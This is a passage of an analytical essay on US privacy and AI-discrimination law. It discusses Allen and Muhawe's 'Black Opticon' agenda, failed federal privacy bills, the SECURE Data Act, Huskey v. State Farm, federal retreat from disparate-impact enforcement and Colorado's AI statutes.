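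The committee approved the bill 53–2 in July 2022, but it never reached the House floor. In *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026), a privacy lawyer explains that lawmakers from California and other states did not want a federal law to override their states' laws. Both committee votes against the bill came from California Democrats, and House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also from California, declined to bring it forward in that form. In the Senate, Commerce Committee chair Maria Cantwell considered its enforcement too weak.

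California's objection looks different when judged by Allen's agenda. The state's privacy act does not forbid racial discrimination, and the federal bill would have left state civil-rights laws in place. Black Californians might have lost some privacy rights under the bill, but they would have gained a rule against discriminatory uses of data and a way to enforce it. Allen's argument that a reform's general merits can hide its effect on one group applies here, although she and Muhawe do not apply it to California.

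### The American Privacy Rights Act

Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who then chaired the House committee, tried again in April 2024 with the American Privacy Rights Act. Its antidiscrimination rule covered the same characteristics as section 207. It had exceptions like Maryland's for self-testing and for diversifying applicants or customers. It also let companies advertise economic opportunities to underrepresented groups.

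The bill would also have required large companies to evaluate algorithms that posed a consequential risk of harm before using them, and to publish impact assessments. Unlike Virginia's unpublished assessments, these would have let civil-rights groups look for racial patterns that no single customer could detect.

The bill dealt mainly with exclusion. Its limits on collection might have left police less data to buy, but an early draft exempted governments and anyone handling data on their behalf, according to Reason's *New Privacy Rights Act Exempts Government and Gives More Power*. A company like Geofeedia could have claimed that exemption for work it did for the police.

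In June 2024 a new draft of the bill, prepared for the House committee, dropped both the antidiscrimination rule and the algorithm assessments. Allen and Muhawe write that the House of Representatives stripped them out, but the House never voted on the change. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law withdrew its support for the bill and urged members to vote against it. Its *Civil Society Organizations Urge Markup Delay for Privacy Bill* reports that it joined the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the American Civil Liberties Union and 53 other organizations in asking the House committee to postpone its vote and restore the provisions. The House committee's leaders canceled the session shortly before it was due to start, and the bill expired when that Congress ended.

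The sponsors do not appear to have explained the removal publicly. The most likely reason is that they needed Republican votes. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on Cantwell's committee, had said in April that he could not support a privacy bill that made the FTC a referee of "DEI compliance". House Republican leaders also disliked the bill, for reasons that included private lawsuits as well as civil rights. Allen and Muhawe connect the removal to the national campaign against DEI and note that the provisions imposed significant new obligations on business.

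A more principled argument for leaving such provisions out is that discrimination in housing, credit and employment is already illegal, and a second set of rules enforced by a consumer agency could conflict with the first. A company might also be liable for unequal effects that it could not detect without collecting data on race. The exception for self-testing partly addresses this problem. It is harder to accept that existing law is enough in a case like the missing loan offer in Richmond.

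The removal is also a problem for Allen's preference for race-conscious law. The provisions protected people of every race and were still removed, so a bill that named Black Americans would probably have been even harder to pass. The civil-rights groups gave up a bill that would still have limited data collection for everyone, including Black Americans. Their choice makes more sense because the bill would also have overridden many state privacy laws.

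### Federal privacy legislation in late 2026

House Republicans, led by Representative John Joyce of Pennsylvania, introduced the main current bill, the SECURE Data Act, in April 2026. All its sponsors are Republicans. The bill would let people see, correct and delete their data and opt out of targeted advertising, data sales and profiling for important decisions. Companies would need consent to process sensitive data. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Contextualizing the Proposed SECURE Data Act in the State Privacy Landscape* describes the bill as most similar to the narrower state laws, such as those of Kentucky, Iowa and Utah.

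The bill has only a narrow antidiscrimination clause. It bars companies from processing personal data in violation of federal antidiscrimination law, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Virginia's clause also covers violations of state law. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights warns in its *Leadership Conference Letter to Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Subcommittee* (2026) that the bill would allow algorithmic discrimination and "digital redlining". This warning is overstated for conduct that federal law already forbids, but accurate about the gap that section 207 would have filled. The coalition also objects that the bill's definition of sensitive data leaves out what companies infer about people.

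The bill would override any state law that "relates to" its provisions, according to Zweifel-Keegan and Botero's *SECURE Data Act*. It has no private right of action and leaves enforcement to the FTC and state attorneys general. At a June hearing, Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, said the bill would stop Maryland from banning the sale of sensitive data and would invalidate state civil-rights laws, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). Its effect on state civil-rights laws is uncertain because courts would have to decide what "relates to" means. The bill much more clearly threatens state privacy statutes, including Virginia's new ban on selling location data and Minnesota's rule on perceived race.

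California's privacy agency opposes the SECURE Data Act and asked Congress to set a minimum standard that states could exceed (CalPrivacy, *California Privacy Protection Agency Releases Letter Opposing the SECURE Data Act*, 2026). The attorneys general of Virginia and California and more than a dozen others, all Democrats, also oppose the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Among a Dozen States Opposing Federal Privacy Bill* (2026).

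Supporters say that a single standard would protect people in states that have no privacy law and spare businesses from following different rules in different states. Americans for Tax Reform's *23 Center-Right Groups Urge House Committee to Advance SECURE Data Act* also praises the bill for not enriching trial lawyers. The argument about uncovered states matters for Allen's agenda because a Black Mississippian would gain rights under the bill, while a Black Minnesotan would lose some. A federal minimum would help the Mississippian without hurting the Minnesotan, so the argument supports a national law better than it supports overriding the states.

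Some Republicans share Allen's doubts about relying on consent. Representative Cliff Bentz of Oregon told the hearing that he often scrolls quickly through privacy policies and clicks "yes".

The bill has little chance of passing before this Congress ends in January 2027. LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) showed no committee vote by the end of August. In September, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, told Quinlan that the likelihood of a comprehensive law this year was "vanishingly small".

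Some narrower bills have drawn more agreement, while others are at an early stage. In June, House negotiators reached a bipartisan deal on children's online safety that includes privacy and data-broker provisions, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026). On December 3, Representative April McClain Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, introduced the Federal Data Stewardship Act. She describes it in *Representative April McClain Delaney Introduces Bill to Strengthen Privacy Protections* (2026) as a way for Americans to hold the administration accountable for how it handles their personal data. The bill addresses the government's own conduct, which the broader consumer bills mostly do not cover.

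## Algorithmic accountability and AI policy

Most privacy rules limit what a company may collect, keep or sell. They help less when a customer wants the company to have her data. A homeowner with a leaking roof will send her insurer photographs, receipts and her address. If software then marks her claim as suspicious and her white neighbor's as routine, opting out of data sales won't help her, and deleting her file would make her claim fail.

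In Part V of their 2025 article, Allen and Muhawe add two problems to the three harms of the Black Opticon: biased automated decisions and the use of personal data to mislead Black voters.

Allen and Muhawe argue that the scores produced by automated decision software "reflect the biases of their human creators," while its supporters say that software is more consistent and neutral than people are. Their own example of predictive policing in Chicago suggests that biased creators are only part of the problem. Software that forecasts crime learns from past police records. If officers patrolled Black neighborhoods more heavily, they recorded more crime there, and police who follow the forecast will return. This can happen even if nobody who wrote the software is prejudiced. A law against intentional discrimination will therefore miss many of these cases, which is why the doctrine of disparate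 impact matters so much to Allen's agenda.

Their evidence on voting is weaker. They attribute part of the fall in Black turnout in 2016 to online misinformation aimed at Black voters. The targeting is well documented, but 2016 was also the first presidential election since 2004 without Barack Obama on the ballot, so the drop can't show how much either factor mattered.

Allen and Muhawe also doubt that people can protect themselves. In the book *Obfuscation*, Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum suggest feeding false information into data systems. Allen and Muhawe warn that this could backfire on Black people, who already face stereotypes of dishonesty.

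### Four federal measures

The Biden White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in 2022. It set out five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. The last two would let a homeowner with a delayed insurance claim learn that software had sorted it and ask a person to review it. But the White House stated in a disclaimer that the Blueprint was not binding. Allen and Muhawe acknowledge this and still praise the Blueprint for charting a course toward a more just society, which is generous given that nobody could enforce it.

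President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, had more force because federal agencies had to obey it. Section 7, on equity and civil rights, directed agencies to address discrimination by AI systems, including in criminal justice, and to coordinate their enforcement. On hiring discrimination, it only directed the Labor Department to publish guidance for federal contractors, although Allen and Muhawe write that the order prohibited such discrimination. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025. Three days later he issued his own, which called for AI free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas."

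The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 would have been hard to undo, because only Congress can repeal a statute. It would have directed the Federal Trade Commission to require impact assessments from companies that automate critical decisions about housing, education, jobs, health or credit. The commission would also have kept a public repository where people could look up which decisions a company had automated, what data it used and how to contest the result. This would have made discrimination easier to find, which is the first step toward Allen's aim of racial impact neutrality, although the bill did not forbid discrimination.

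Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Eliminating Bias in Algorithmic Systems Act, or BIAS Act, in December 2023. It would have required every federal agency that uses, funds or oversees algorithms to have a civil-rights office with experts on algorithmic bias. It would thus have covered public bodies, which consumer privacy laws usually exempt. Like Gillibrand's proposed data agency, though, it depended on officials caring about the problem once in the job. Both bills expired when their respective Congresses ended.

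### Allen's place in AI governance debates

In her 2025 article, Allen writes about discrimination caused by AI systems already in use. People who want to govern AI disagree about whether to prioritize harms of this kind or those that more capable systems might cause.

The Biden order covered both. Its main requirement for companies was that developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government. It defined these models by their potential to evade human control or to help people build weapons or launch cyberattacks. Allen and Muhawe discuss the order's testing and reporting as protection against biased or harmful output. Their assessment of AI policy does not discuss catastrophic risk or alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, so it is no basis for attributing a view on either to Allen.

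A rule written for one concern can fail to address the other. The order's reporting duty initially applied to models trained with enormous computing power. An insurer's program for sorting claims would have fallen far below that threshold, however unfairly it treated Black customers.

### Three claims about privacy and civil rights

Advocates often say that privacy is a civil right. Allen and Muhawe separate this slogan into three claims and accept all three in some form.

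The first claim is that privacy protects civil rights. In 1958 the Supreme Court let the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) withhold its membership list from the state of Alabama, where members could have lost their jobs or been killed if exposed. Even Thurgood Marshall, the association's leading lawyer, had at first urged it to comply. Black students had weaker protection in a later case. A state college in Oneonta, New York, gave police the names and addresses of its Black male students to help them find one possibly Black suspect. The students sued, but a federal appeals court held in 1997 that the officials were immune because it was unclear whether an emergency exception in student-privacy law allowed the release.

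The second claim is that civil rights also protect privacy. People need a home and a way to pay for it before they can have much of a private life, and fair housing and employment laws help them get both.

The third claim is that privacy is itself a civil right. Allen and Muhawe find that American law does not yet treat it as one, but they think it should. They draw on the legal scholar Robin West, who argues that civil rights include whatever people need to take part in civic life, not only equal treatment. An insurer that spied on all its customers equally could violate a civil right to privacy even though it did not discriminate.

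Calling privacy a civil right would not resolve conflicts between privacy and equality. In *State v. Mann*, an 1829 case about violence against an enslaved woman, a North Carolina judge observed that masters' cruelty generally escaped notice "by reason of its privacy." Enforcing equality often requires records that a strict privacy rule would keep closed. The privacy scholar Alan Westin worried that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 required the government to gather more personal data.

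Allen and Muhawe also doubt that calling data privacy a civil right achieves much. Brazil's 2014 law, whose title translates as "Civil Rights Framework for the Internet", did not restrain facial recognition there. In June 2024 more than thirty American civil-rights organizations wrote to the FTC about data privacy without calling it a civil right. Allen and Muhawe write that the movement to call it one "may have peaked." They therefore suggest that existing civil-rights laws might be easier to use, but add that no legal strategy will succeed without the political will to fight discrimination.

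That last point is convincing about passing laws, since most of the federal measures they praise failed or depended on a single president. It is less convincing about existing laws, because a person who can sue under an old statute doesn't need the current administration's agreement.

### Huskey v. State Farm

Allen and Muhawe mention one such lawsuit in a footnote. Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner, sued the insurer State Farm in federal court in Illinois in December 2022, and Riian Wynn later joined her. They allege that software State Farm used to screen claims for fraud put Black customers through more trouble than white ones. The complaint relied on data from about 800 Midwestern homeowners, Courthouse News reported. In that data, Black customers were 39 percent more likely to have to submit extra paperwork and 20 percent more likely to need more than three dealings with State Farm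 employees before settling a claim.

The plaintiffs sued under the Fair Housing Act of 1968, which was not written with algorithms in mind. In September 2023 the judge dismissed two of their three claims under the act, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*. She ruled that State Farm had not made anyone's home "unavailable" and that a section on housing finance did not cover insurers. The surviving claim concerns discriminatory terms and services connected with the sale of housing, which she read as covering homeowners' insurance. She also held that the plaintiffs had plausibly linked the racial disparities to State Farm's software.

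Proving that link has been much harder. At a hearing in February 2024, a magistrate judge noted that neither he nor the plaintiffs knew whether the alleged tools existed, and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure." He limited the first stage of evidence-gathering to algorithmic tools for sorting claims and told the parties to start by identifying them. In January 2025 the court granted State Farm a protective order and refused to compel the disclosures the plaintiffs wanted. Evidence-gathering was still going on in February 2026, and no court has decided whether State Farm discriminated. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists the plaintiffs' request to represent a class of Black policyholders as pending.

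The case supports the view that existing law can be easier to use, because the plaintiffs got into court without waiting for Congress. But existing law may not be enough, since more than three years after suing, they were still gathering evidence about software that a public register could have disclosed from the start. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would have created such a register, though it did not clearly cover insurance claims.

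Suing a company that only supplies the software can be even harder. In February 2026 a federal appeals court ruled for CoreLogic, which sold landlords an AI tenant-screening tool. According to MLex's *CoreLogic beats US claims over algorithmic report on appeal* (2026), the judges rejected a lower court's view that the Fair Housing Act excludes certain types of defendants, but agreed that CoreLogic had not caused the denial of housing. State Farm can't make quite the same argument, because it handles its customers' claims itself.

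### Federal policy on disparate impact

Huskey's lawsuit depends on disparate impact, and the federal government has stopped supporting the doctrine. In the April 2025 order that had the FTC review its pending cases, President Trump also told agencies to make disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles workers' complaints, told its staff that year to close pending charges based only on disparate impact. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed the doctrine from its rules for organizations it funds.

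None of this ends private suits under the Fair Housing Act, because neither a president nor an agency can overrule the Supreme Court's 2015 decision on that law. But plaintiffs have lost the help of federal investigators, who can obtain a company's records before anyone files a lawsuit, whereas Huskey has had to fight for them in court.

Business groups also want courts to narrow the doctrine. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Sixela Investment Group v Hope Federal Credit Union*, the Chamber asked a federal appeals court in February 2026 to hold that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow disparate-impact claims at all. The lender won in August. According to the Chamber, the appeals court ruled that the trial court had properly decided the claim without a trial, which is a narrower holding than the Chamber requested.

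### Colorado and the fight over state AI laws

Colorado went further than Congress in 2024, when it passed a law requiring companies that developed or used AI for important decisions to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The law never took full effect. The legislature postponed it, and in April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. On May 14 the state repealed it and replaced it with the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, which requires compliance from January 1, 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026).

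PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents the new act as a shift from regulating the technology toward regulating its real-world outcomes. For Allen's agenda it looks more like a loss. The draft rules require meaningful human review, which could help someone whose application the software wrongly rejected. But a reviewer who sees one file at a time won't notice that the software rejects Black applicants more often. Even the replacement is uncertain, because enforcement remained suspended in October over xAI's suit (Mills 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*).

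A separate 2021 Colorado law forbids insurers to use outside consumer data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, including when they handle claims. A Coloradan in Huskey's position could therefore complain to an insurance regulator with the power to examine the software.

Republicans in Washington have tried repeatedly to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing them. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican lawmakers were circulating similar language that November. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that another administration proposal, in July 2026, singled out Colorado's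 ban on algorithmic discrimination. Colorado had already repealed that ban.

Some Democrats would accept a temporary override. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, drafted a bill that would block state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that the override would cover laws on AI development. If courts read "development" narrowly, a state could still regulate how an insurer or landlord uses a finished system, and most of the harms Allen describes come from such uses.

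The privacy group EPIC contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). EPIC is right that a president cannot cancel a state statute by executive order. Its claim about agencies is weaker, because a federal regulation can override state law if Congress gave the agency power to issue it. Courts can also strike down a state law that violates the Constitution, which is why lawsuits like xAI's matter.

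Civil-rights groups are relying more on the states as federal enforcement shrinks. In September 2026 the Leadership Conference's technology center published *Our Tech, Our Future*, by Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues. In one essay, the civil-rights lawyer Damon Hewitt calls state law "critical" to protecting civil rights. In another, Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, advises employers to test hiring software on their own data and monitor its effects once it is in use. She points out that such software must already comply with federal and state law. However, employers who ignore her advice face less risk of federal enforcement than when she chaired the commission.

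### Do bias rules burden developers or require racial balancing?

Companies object first to the cost. In October, the Chamber's Jordan Crenshaw complained in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) that Colorado's final rules would appear shortly before companies had to obey them, and that the state had not estimated what compliance would cost. He asked for at least twelve months. The attorney general had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw replied that the promise does not bind future enforcement. Banks and technology companies also warned of conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

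These are good reasons to give companies more time and clearer rules, but not to let them leave their software untested. Crenshaw's complaint about the attorney general also resembles Allen's complaint about Virginia, because both object to relying on an official's attitude. A clearly written statute would make businesses less dependent on an official's restraint and Black consumers less dependent on an official's enthusiasm.

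A deeper objection is that rules against unequal effects push companies to treat people differently by race. President Trump argued in a December 2025 order that Colorado's original law "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

An example shows why this worry is reasonable. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims from each of two groups, and 200 claims from the first group and 100 from the second are fraudulent. In each group, the insurer's software catches 80 percent of the fraudulent claims, and half of the claims it flags are fraudulent. Although the software is equally reliable for both groups by these measures, it wrongly flags 160 of the 800 legitimate claims in the first group (20 percent) and 80 of the 900 in the second (about 9 percent). To equalize those error rates without making the software more accurate, the insurer might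 have to use a different cutoff for each group.

But disparate-impact law does not demand that. Under the Fair Housing Act, plaintiffs must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The company can then defend the practice as necessary for a legitimate purpose, but the plaintiffs can still win by identifying a less discriminatory way to achieve that purpose, for example by showing that the software works almost as well without ZIP codes. Removing ZIP codes would change the rule for every customer and would not classify anyone by race, though a court hostile to race-conscious motives might still object to the reason for the change.

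The Supreme Court insisted on proof of causation in 2015 partly because it feared that companies would adopt racial quotas to avoid lawsuits. This requirement answers much of the objection. It also means that a disparity alone won't win Huskey's case, so she needs to know what software State Farm uses.

The arithmetic also assumes that the insurer knows which claims were fraudulent. If its software learned from adjusters' suspicions, and adjusters were quicker to suspect Black customers, the higher rate in the first group may result from discrimination. Correcting that bias would make the results more accurate. An insurer could check by investigating a random sample of claims from both groups, including claims the software had passed as routine.
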